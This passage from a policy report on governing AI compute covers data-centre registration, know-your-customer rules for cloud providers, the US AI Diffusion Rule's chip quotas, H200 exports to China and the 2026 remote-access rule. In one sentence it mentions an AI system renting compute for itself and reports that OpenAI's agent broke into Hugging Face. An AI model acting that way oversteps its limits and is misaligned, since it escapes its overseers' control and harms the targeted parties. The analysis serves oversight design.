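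The results for large runs are also uncertain. The largest published run of the kind that Rahman simulates used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of California's threshold, and the experiments behind the efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman expects the general finding to hold but has less confidence in the exact figures for the largest runs. The study is strong evidence that a speed limit on single clusters would be inadequate under a strict treaty, but weaker evidence that anyone could secretly build one of the world's best models this way.

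The paper recommends registering a cluster if it exceeds a limit on either computing speed or memory. The memory attached to the chips restricts how large a model one site can train efficiently. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a limit on speed alone is too lenient towards them. To match the treaty's limit, Rahman proposes a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. In the simulation, adding the memory limit forced the developer to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and raised the cost of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half.

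The same idea would work with a higher threshold. A memory limit to match 100,000 H100s, at 80 GB per chip, would be 8 million GB. This would close the gap between types of chip, but a developer could still divide its hardware among a few very large sites, each just below the limit. That developer would lose less efficiency than the one in the simulation, because larger sites need fewer exchanges with one another.

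Under the American proposal, the developer would still have had to report the training run, because that requirement applied wherever the chips were. But BIS would have lost an independent reason to suspect a developer that did not report. A lower cluster threshold would help, as would a rule that counts linked data centres together. Whether to count them together is also a question under the US remote-access rule of November 2026.

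Developers may combine sites because no single place can supply enough electricity, so regulators should not treat every distributed run as an attempt at evasion. Rahman cites an analysis by Sevilla and Troynikov, who judged it feasible to join 23 large data centres, drawing a total of 10 GW, into one training system.

More sites also require more purchases, technicians and landlords, and any of these might alert the authorities. For this reason, Rahman recommends combining cluster registration with a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Limiting everyone's internet speed would also hinder distributed training, but Rahman rejects this as an extreme burden on the public.

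### Capacity without purpose

Regulators can use registration to estimate the most computation an operator could have done. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster at the American threshold performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for 12 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. But the register would not show whether the owner had trained 12 models, trained none and served customers all year, or used the chips to choose advertisements.

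It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a building contains AI chips. Cryptocurrency mines, like AI data centres, draw a high, steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten note that US energy officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, some of them as large as 500 MW.

Finding out what the chips are doing requires access to the operator's records or to the hardware. Belfield wants the largest data centres to give auditors anonymised usage reports. In one method he describes, the auditor also sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation itself, which protects trade secrets, but also can't tell from the delay whether the chip is training a model or serving customers. Inspectors could later visit to check the reports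 against the machines.

An operator can also change what a cluster is used for between reports. It might train a model in January and use the same cluster for inference by March, then send a quarterly report that describes only the hardware. A facility rule is therefore more useful for finding where a regulator should look than for enforcing a limit on research, such as the shares of compute in the pacing proposals. It does give early warning, because a company has to build a data centre before it can use one.

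### Landlords and tenants

Many data centres are shared. In a colocation site, the landlord provides the building, electricity and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said such landlords may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing, according to The Jakarta Post. He also said that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators, which had never had to disclose their customers. The trade ministry had no details of the operators' customers in China.

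The government's statements about tenants show the effect of this ignorance. On 12 November, Johari said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Six days later, in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, he said Malaysia had not yet received evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules. With a register of chips and their owners, the ministry could have started by checking whether the chips were still there.

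Malaysia soon had to give data-centre operators instructions anyway. On 24 November, the United States added Megaspeed and six related entities to its trade blacklist. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, was under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Malaysia then had its investment agency tell operators not to host these firms, lease them space or provide them with services, as The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reported. Operators can easily refuse a tenant whose name is on a list, but a blacklisted firm that rents computing power from one of their tenants is much harder to recognise.

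Shared sites also make it unclear who should report. Suppose two unrelated tenants each keep 60,000 H100s in the same building, on separate networks. Both tenants would have to report if BIS measured speed with 8-bit numbers, but neither would if it used 16-bit numbers. The landlord would not report in either case, because it owns no chips. The EU's energy rule would cover the site, but its figures would combine both tenants' machines. Malaysia's plan places the duty on data centres, although the tenants may be the ones that import the chips.

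A workable rule would probably require both the landlord and the owner of the chips to report. The landlord knows how much power the site has and who rents space in it, while the chip owner knows how many chips there are and how they are connected. A regulator could compare the two reports, and a tenant that failed to file would still appear in the landlord's. But when the chip owner is a cloud company, its customers decide what to compute, and they would not appear in either report.

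## The cloud customer: know-your-customer rules for compute

Cloud companies record how many chips each customer rents and for how long so that they can bill them. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would build on those records by requiring compute providers to check who their largest customers are and who owns them, and to report some of them to the government. Although the customer is the regulatory unit, the provider would have to do the checking and reporting, just as banks have to check their account holders.

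### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed a scheme for the United States, partly to close a gap in export controls. Since October 2022 the US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity first.

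A bill in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim thought a ban would take business from American companies and push China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere. They also saw an advantage in renting, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer does and cut the customer off at any time, whereas the US can neither take back a chip that has left for China nor control its use.

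Their scheme has four parts:

- The government sets a threshold in total FLOP and reviews it regularly. Providers can estimate each customer's total from the chip-hours on its bill.
- Providers gather information about customers above the threshold, watch for fraud, keep records and report anyone who fits a "high-risk" profile that the government has defined.
- The Department of Commerce hires the experts to run and enforce the scheme.
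- The US persuades other countries to adopt similar rules, so that customers can't avoid the checks by renting abroad.

Egan and Heim also wanted providers to make sure each customer is a real legal entity, in case an AI system tried to rent compute for itself. That risk was speculative in 2023, but it seems less so since OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face.

### Securing, record-keeping, verifying and enforcing

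In 2024, a larger group that included Egan and Heim proposed a wider role for providers. They compared providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board.

The provider's first job is to secure the building, the hardware and the network, while the customer protects its own software and data. These precautions probably stop opportunistic attackers but not a state's hackers, so the paper suggests stricter standards for providers that can host frontier training.

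Record-keeping requires little more of providers than they do already. If a model causes harm, investigators can use the records to find out who trained or ran it. The provider could keep the details confidential until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them.

Verifying is more active, because the provider checks the customer's claims. For example, if a developer said it was training several small models rather than one large one, the provider would check whether the developer's use of the chips fit that claim. The provider could also ask for proof that the developer had notified the government of a large training run.

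As an enforcer, the provider would slow down, limit or cut off a customer that broke the rules. It could easily close an account, but to block one particular model it would have to look at the customer's code or data. This role also gives some companies power over their competitors. For instance, Google rents chips to Anthropic and trains rival models. Heim and colleagues therefore want formal rules on when a provider must withhold compute, and a way for developers to appeal.

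### What a provider can learn without reading the work

| Data | What it shows | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
| Chips rented and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic | Whether a job looks like training or inference | Yes, but probably at a cost in efficiency |
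| Activity inside each server | The same, in more detail | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code, data and model | What the customer is doing | The provider doesn't normally see these |

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. With 16-bit numbers, the bill implies:

- At peak speed: 28.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ = 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- At 40% of peak: 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

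With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the provider would report this customer on the first calculation but not on the second. The customer's bill gives an upper limit on the compute used, and measurements from the chips can narrow the estimate. Even then, the total may cover many small jobs rather than one training run.

A provider can look at how the chips behave to tell training from inference. In 2024, a frontier training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the outside world. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they or their competitors already often collected such data to improve their services.

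Software can do some of this sorting. In one set of experiments, it identified which of ten kinds of AI model a job involved with 95% accuracy. But the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, so real workloads would be harder to classify. A 5% error rate may also be too high. A provider with 200 large jobs would misclassify about ten of them, and might report an innocent customer to the government. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declaration with the measurements, and investigating doubtful cases.

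A provider cannot tell from this data whether a developer tested its model for dangerous capabilities, or whether an experiment was meant to improve safety. It could therefore help enforce a threshold for training compute, but not a cap on capabilities research. Confidential computing might eventually help, because it runs a job in an isolated part of the hardware that can confirm one fact about the job without revealing the rest.

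### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The US government came close to adopting a version of KYC for compute. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal combined President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a 2021 executive order against foreign hackers who use American servers.

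Cloud companies would have had to run customer identification programmes and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The checks would have extended to beneficial owners, the people or companies that ultimately own or control a customer. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models, for which the 2023 order set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

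The department could have ordered a provider to restrict a foreign customer, or customers in an entire jurisdiction, if there was a pattern of malicious cyber activity, but not to stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might later misuse the model.

The proposal covered only foreign customers because it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Under the 2023 order, American developers were to report their own training runs, but no provider had to check their reports. For this reason, Heim and colleagues wanted to extend KYC to domestic developers.

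The identity checks had no compute threshold, unlike Egan and Heim's scheme. A student in Brazil who rented one small server would have had to prove her identity, as would a company renting 50,000 chips. To find out which customers were foreign, providers would presumably have had to question their American customers too.

The industry group i2Coalition (2024) had "grave concerns" about the effects on internet companies, users' privacy and ultimately national security. ITIF, a technology think tank, agreed with the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but expected the measures to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out computing power.) These objections are much weaker against a scheme limited to the largest AI customers, because there are few of them and most are companies,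 whose data European privacy law protects less strictly than that of individuals.

Foreign customers may still dislike having an American company report on them to Washington. Microsoft had to give the US government access to at least 42,000 accounts in 2022 under a foreign-intelligence law, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government, which would then share some of the information.

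The proposal seems to have stalled. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks rested mainly on the 2021 order, which Trump signed at the end of his first term. Even so, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an automated record of the proposal, listed no final rule or effective date in February 2026. An export rule on remote access has since made some customer checks compulsory, in November 2026.

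### From a few long jobs to millions of requests

Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme. Inference is harder to monitor than training, partly because there are so many requests. In May 2026, a customer in the highest of Anthropic's four standard tiers could send up to 4,000 requests a minute to its models, or 5.8 million a day.

The company that rents out the chips cannot see who sends these requests. Oracle knows that OpenAI uses the Abilene site, and it could probably tell whether the chips there were running training or inference, but only OpenAI knows which customers are using its models. For inference, the duty to identify customers therefore has to fall on whoever sells access to the model, which may be the developer or a cloud company that offers the developer's models.

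Monitoring individual requests also intrudes more on privacy. A record that a company rented 50,000 chips in March is commercially sensitive, but a record of someone's questions to a chatbot may reveal an illness or a legal dispute. Ansari compares this monitoring to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting, and notes that it is unclear how much of it existing privacy laws would allow. A request can also come from one country, go to a company based in a second and run on chips in a third, so several sets of laws may apply.

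Companies already do some of this monitoring for their own purposes. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse, although approved customers can opt out. Google keeps prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models on its cloud, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, regardless of Anthropic's own policy. A regulator could require less than this, such as a count of each customer's tokens, which shows how heavily the customer uses a model without anyone reading the text.

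Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference, based mainly on the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Readiness | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying technology in commercial use | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying account holders, limiting request rates, suspending access |
| About two to three years away | 2 | Proof that a request ran in an isolated part of the hardware |
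| About five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Using the energy consumed by each request as a regulatory measure |

Ansari considers seven of the 15 available measures central for a national regulator: token counts, identity checks, licences for access, filters on what models produce, limits on where inference runs, rate limits and the power to suspend a service. Only the filters strictly have to examine content, so a regulator could avoid much of the privacy problem by starting with the other six.

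The figure of 15 counts commercial products rather than systems that a regulator could rely on. Ansari also rated how well each measure would work against different opponents, and judged 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources but only three adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state-level organisation that ran the models itself, since it could use its own hardware and avoid the commercial platforms. These are one researcher's ratings. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven measures, agreed on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

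Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own computer also escapes these checks, because no company runs the model for them.

### Developers without a provider

Large developers can also do without an outside cloud provider. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI accounted for about half of the compute that the five leading developers used in December 2025. Much of the hardware those three used probably belonged to their own corporate groups, so a rule that covered only outside customers could miss much of the computing it was designed to find.

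Egan and Heim suggested that the definition of a provider might include companies that supply compute to themselves. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. But applying KYC to internal use removes its main advantage, which is that someone other than the developer does the checking. A company that reports on its own AI laboratory has a strong reason to understate what the laboratory is doing. Close partners may also have a reason to cover for each other, for instance when a cloud company has invested in the developer that rents its chips.

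The paper's answers include protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections and perhaps licences for large providers. Belfield's usage reports would also help, because an outside auditor would receive them. But a regulator that uses these measures is supervising a firm or a data centre, and KYC adds little to that.

### Several providers and one customer

A developer can also split a training run between providers. Suppose it rents 50,000 H100s from one provider for 30 days, then moves the half-trained model to a similar cluster at another provider for 30 more. At 40% of peak speed, each provider records 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The full run uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the developer stays below that threshold at each provider.

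Heim and colleagues propose that providers consider how fast a customer can compute as well as the total compute used. A cluster of 50,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days, so a rule covering any customer able to reach that total within 90 days would catch both rentals. It would not catch a developer that rented 25,000 chips from each of four providers at once.

The paper also argues that splitting a run is impractical if the threshold is just above the size of existing models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep its use of each below the threshold, and few companies have enough chips to rent out. This is a good argument about models far above the threshold, but a developer that wanted to use 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only two providers.

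Shared reporting is a better answer. Heim and colleagues propose that providers exchange information in a form that protects customers' secrets, though they warn that this could raise antitrust problems. It may be simpler for every provider to report to the government, which would add up the figures. If providers reported each customer that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer would again need at least ten providers to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP unnoticed. But 10²⁵ FLOP costs only about $14 million to rent on the earlier assumptions, so the government would receive reports on many more ordinary companies.

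The government can add up the figures correctly only if it can recognise the same customer under different names. Three subsidiaries of one company could rent from three different providers, so each report would have to name the ultimate parent. Banks already investigate the owners of their riskiest customers, sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports. Compute providers could afford to do the same for the few customers that rent tens of thousands of chips.

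Providers' willingness to check their customers is less certain. Nscale earned most of its 2025 revenue from ByteDance's subsidiary Spring, and a provider that depends so heavily on one customer has little reason to scrutinise it. Regulators would need to inspect the checks and penalise careless providers.

### Resellers

A reseller rents compute in bulk and resells it to its own customers, so the original provider may know only the reseller. The 2024 proposal dealt with this by requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers too. This requirement would be harder to enforce if one reseller supplied another, because the checks could fail at each additional company.

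The proposal also covered only American cloud companies and their resellers. Aolani, which planned to run its own cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia, is neither, so it apparently would not have had to check its customers.

Heim and colleagues see international rules as the long-term solution. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore those standards risk losing easy access to the American banking system. In the same way, the US and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that require their compute providers to identify large customers. Heim and colleagues warn that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the US and its partners led in making the chips. This approach would bring companies like Aolani under KYC rules by putting pressure on their governments.

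## The nation: chip quotas in the US AI Diffusion Rule

A regulator that sets a quota on a country's chip imports does not have to identify every cloud customer there. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set such quotas for most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. It exempted close allies, kept the near-ban on sales to US adversaries and limited how many chips other countries could buy. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

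### Three groups of countries

The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's 15,800, and some slower chips that are fast for their size. It also covered chips that factories abroad make with American technology, which includes Nvidia's. BIS sorted countries into three groups:

- **Allies:** the United States and 18 partners, including Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the EU. Companies based there could import chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
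- **Restricted countries:** Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran. BIS would normally refuse a licence.
- **The middle group:** around 150 other countries, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland. Each had a quota.

The restrictions depended on a company's home country as well as the location of the chips. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany would have faced the same near-ban as its parent, and a Brazilian company would have needed a licence for a data centre in France.

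Every country in the middle group had the same quota of 790 million TPP over 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve licences up to that amount and refuse them beyond it. It could double the quota for a country whose government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. Applicants had to attach a firm purchase order, so a company could not use up the quota with chips it had not ordered. BIS also planned a public dashboard showing how much of the quota each country had used, according to the agency's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

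An owner outside the restricted countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A company could not increase its allowance by setting up subsidiaries, because the rule defined the owner as the ultimate parent. BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's quota, so these imports would not have reduced it.

### Approved operators

Two kinds of company could build beyond the quota once BIS had approved them. A "universal" operator had to be based in an allied country. With one approval it could open data centres anywhere except in the restricted countries, provided that it divided its computing power as follows:

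- no more than 25% outside the allied countries
- no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied countries
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States

The percentages applied to the whole corporate group's AI chips. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, one aim of the rule was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

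A "national" operator could be based anywhere outside the restricted countries, but it needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Its limit in each country rose over time, and BIS tried to keep it about 12 months behind the size of the clusters that would train the most advanced models.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per owner per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
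| Country quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country quota with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National operator, last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator, last quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| National operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

In return, a national operator had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, report its stock of chips twice a year and let officials review its records on site. It also had to explain how it could verify that its chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals between them and secure servers nearby. Both kinds of operator had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips from Chinese companies.

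An approved operator's chips did not count towards the country's quota. If BIS had approved five national operators in India, they could have held a total of 1.6 million H100s there in 2027, 32 times the quota. The quota therefore limited only companies without approval, and BIS regulated the largest buyers as firms.

### A 100,000-chip data centre in Malaysia

Suppose that in late 2025 a company wanted to put 100,000 H100s (1.58 billion TPP) in a new data centre in Malaysia. The rule offered five ways to do this.

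A company buying 1,700 chips a year through small orders would need 59 years to collect about 100,000. But 59 unrelated companies could each buy 1,700 in the same year and keep them in one building, because the small-order exemption applied to each owner rather than each site. Exporters had to tell BIS about any shipment of roughly 200 H100s or more, however, so BIS would probably have noticed.

With ordinary licences, the company could get 50,000 chips, half of what it wanted. No other unapproved company in Malaysia could then get a licence until 2028, unless some of the chips broke down or left the country.

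If Malaysia's government gave the United States assurances, BIS could raise the quota to about 100,000 chips, and the data centre could use all of it. At the H100's exact TPP of 15,832, however, the data centre would still exceed the higher quota by about 200 chips.

A Malaysian company could instead apply to become a national operator. It could then buy up to about 100,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, rising to 120,000 in the first quarter of 2026, without counting against Malaysia's quota. The company would have to meet the security conditions and tell an American agency who its customers were. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both would need approval.

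Finally, a universal operator such as an American cloud company could have built the site. The 100,000 chips could be no more than 7% of its total, so it would have needed at least 1.43 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Google, with about 5 million by Epoch AI's figures, could have put about 350,000 in Malaysia, while a smaller American firm with 500,000 could have put only 35,000 there.

Approval was the best route for a site of this size, and the Bureau of Industry and Security intended the low default quotas to encourage companies to apply. But the universal route favoured companies that were already very large, nearly all of them American.

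### The case for national quotas

A national quota requires the regulator to deal with far fewer parties than a customer-based rule does. BIS would have had to keep one running total for each of about 150 countries, and a few companies sell most of the chips.

The United States can also enforce a quota before the chips leave the seller. It can refuse Nvidia an export licence without inspecting a data centre in Malaysia, and it can fine exporters that break the rules, even though it has no authority over the countries the quotas apply to. This is an advantage over registering data centres abroad. But it only works while the United States controls the supply of the best chips, and an exporter's records do not show where a chip went after delivery.

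Quotas also give the exporting state something to bargain with. A foreign government could double its country's allowance by promising to protect the chips, and a company could escape the quota by improving its security. Heim and colleagues had proposed using similar leverage to spread know-your-customer rules. The AI Diffusion Rule stated in advance what some of these concessions would earn, although it did not specify exactly what a government had to promise.

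BIS itself justified the rule mainly by the risk of theft and smuggling. Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips, and a stolen model can be sent anywhere in the world within minutes. BIS wanted the largest clusters in countries where it considered these risks low. It also recognised that American developers might need to build abroad and that other countries would benefit from advanced AI, so it put no new restrictions on using models through apps and APIs. For example, a Malaysian hospital could still have queried an American model running in Virginia.

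### Objections from allies and industry

Many people in the American technology industry warned that the rule would disrupt and harm US companies, according to the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). The Trump administration's Commerce Department agreed, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and undermined diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). It also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

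Critics fairly complained that the rule was complex, but much of the complexity came from exceptions that let companies avoid the quotas. BIS expected only about 800 extra filings, and lost sales would probably have cost the industry more than the paperwork. A country that reached its quota could also buy Chinese chips, which would not count towards a quota on American exports, though this depends on how many good chips China can spare.

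Friendly countries had good reason to feel slighted. Ten EU members were on the list of allies and 17 were not, so France could import chips freely while Poland, also a NATO member, had a quota. The EU is a single market, and a company choosing between the two countries for a large data centre would have had an obvious reason to choose France.

Giving every country in the middle group the same quota was also hard to justify. India, with 1.4 billion people, could import as many chips as Malta, with about half a million. Quotas based on population or GDP would look fairer but would not necessarily make anyone safer, because 50,000 chips can train the same model in either country. A limit for each company or site would have better served BIS's aim of keeping unapproved clusters small. For example, India could have divided its quota among 50 universities, each with too few chips to come close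 to training a frontier model.

Fixed numbers also go out of date. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 alone had almost 30 times the computing power of a country's basic quota, and more than five times the 270,000 H100s that a national operator could have held. The computing power of the largest single site doubles every seven months, so the operator's limit was about 17 months behind the largest site, rather than the 12 months that BIS intended. BIS planned to review the figures every year, but only for the period after 2027.

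### Suspension and repeal

Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

The announcement did not repeal the rule, which remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance in the meantime. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release was itself a rule. The question matters because agencies have to submit new rules to Congress, which can reject them.

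BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. It had earlier said it planned to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and replace them with something simpler, but it withdrew the final rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The Commerce Department formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, as part of an interim rule on remote access to chips. The repeal removed the country groups and the programme for approving data-centre operators, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department noted in the interim rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). There is therefore no evidence of whether national quotas would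 have reduced smuggling, slowed any country's AI development or driven buyers to China.

### H200 chips for China

As the Trump administration abandoned quotas for the middle group, it introduced a limit on quantity for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences to export these chips to China, but it now decides each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

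A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second, and it was on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips for data centres do not qualify.

Total exports of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the amount that customers in the United States have received for domestic use. The calculation runs from the product's launch to the date of the application. If US customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000 between them, ten times the quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given India. BIS could still refuse any individual sale.

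This limit rises automatically with American sales, unlike a fixed quota. When American customers move on to newer chips, the limit for the old chip stops rising. Each product has its own limit, so China's total depends on how many products qualify and how well each one sold in America. The condition ensures that the United States gets more of each qualifying chip than China does, but it does not cap China's computing power. Chips that China makes, smuggles in or rents abroad do not count towards the limit.

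The exporter must also certify that:

- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for them
- the chips are not for military use or for parties under certain US trade restrictions
- the buyer has described how it checks its own customers, so that banned users cannot rent the chips
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States

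The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including companies whose ultimate parent is based there. A buyer that rents out the chips must also agree not to pass models trained on them to anyone it has not disclosed. Unlike a quota alone, these conditions address who uses the chips. Their weakness is that much of the information comes from the Chinese buyer. A laboratory in the United States can confirm that a chip is an H200, but not who will later use it.

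The January rule did not relax the policy for Chinese companies in other countries. ByteDance could ask a supplier to apply for a licence to send H200s to its data centre in China, but BIS would by default refuse a licence to send the same chips to a ByteDance-owned data centre in Malaysia. ByteDance could still rent chips in Malaysia from a company such as Aolani, because the rule did not cover that arrangement.

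### What a national quota leaves open

A country's chip total does not show who is using the chips. Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singaporean cloud company, has supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A national quota would count the chips in Malaysia towards Malaysia's total.

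A quota would deal haphazardly with cases like ByteDance's plan for 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. If the chips were B200s, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, they would count as roughly 82,000 H100s and exceed Malaysia's basic quota. A plan for 20,000 would count as about 46,000 H100s and fit within it. BIS might still have refused a licence because of the customer, but that check is separate from the quota.

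A quota does not control what the chips are used for either. Like any count of chips, it covers training and inference equally, and it limits how fast a country can compute but not how much it can compute over time. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of 50,000 H100s could perform 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate of the compute behind GPT-5, in 38 days. BIS wanted the quotas to keep unapproved users from reaching the frontier, but a patient developer could have used a whole country's quota to train a model with that much compute.

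BIS partly dealt with this through a separate control on model weights. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more to a company from the middle group or a restricted country, and BIS would normally have refused it. The control did not cover models whose developers had published the weights, or closed models weaker than the best published one.

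The count could also become inaccurate after delivery. Chips that a country lost, resold or moved elsewhere no longer counted towards its quota. Under a literal reading of the rule, a country could have imported replacements for chips that smugglers had taken to China, although BIS could have refused the new licences if it noticed.

Computing that a country's firms rented abroad did not count towards its quota. A Malaysian company could have rented 200,000 H100s in Texas and served customers in Kuala Lumpur without using any of Malaysia's quota. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule made one exception, requiring companies in allied countries that imported chips without a licence to promise not to rent them to firms from other countries for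 training closed models above 10²⁶ operations. Those firms could still rent the chips for smaller training runs and for any inference.

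## The customer's home country: the US remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent advanced American chips in a third country, even though US export controls stopped it from buying them. On 19 November the United States began requiring a licence for much of this renting. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies when a data centre abroad supplies a large amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries, which are again Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, although BIS is still collecting comments on it.

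### From buying chips to renting them

In October 2023 BIS extended its year-old controls on advanced AI chips to shipments anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or Macau. A Chinese company could therefore no longer import the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. But the text left unclear whether a data centre was buying chips "for" a Chinese company if it planned only to rent them to that company.

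Many companies assumed that it was not. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then joined the top ten importers of AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips while renting them appeared to be legal.

BIS addressed rented compute in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the agency said that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag, because the models might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A red flag requires the seller to look into the deal before going ahead, but does not ban it.

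Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has been willing to consider sales to China only of older chips such as the H200, so renting abroad was still the obvious legal way to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### The trigger

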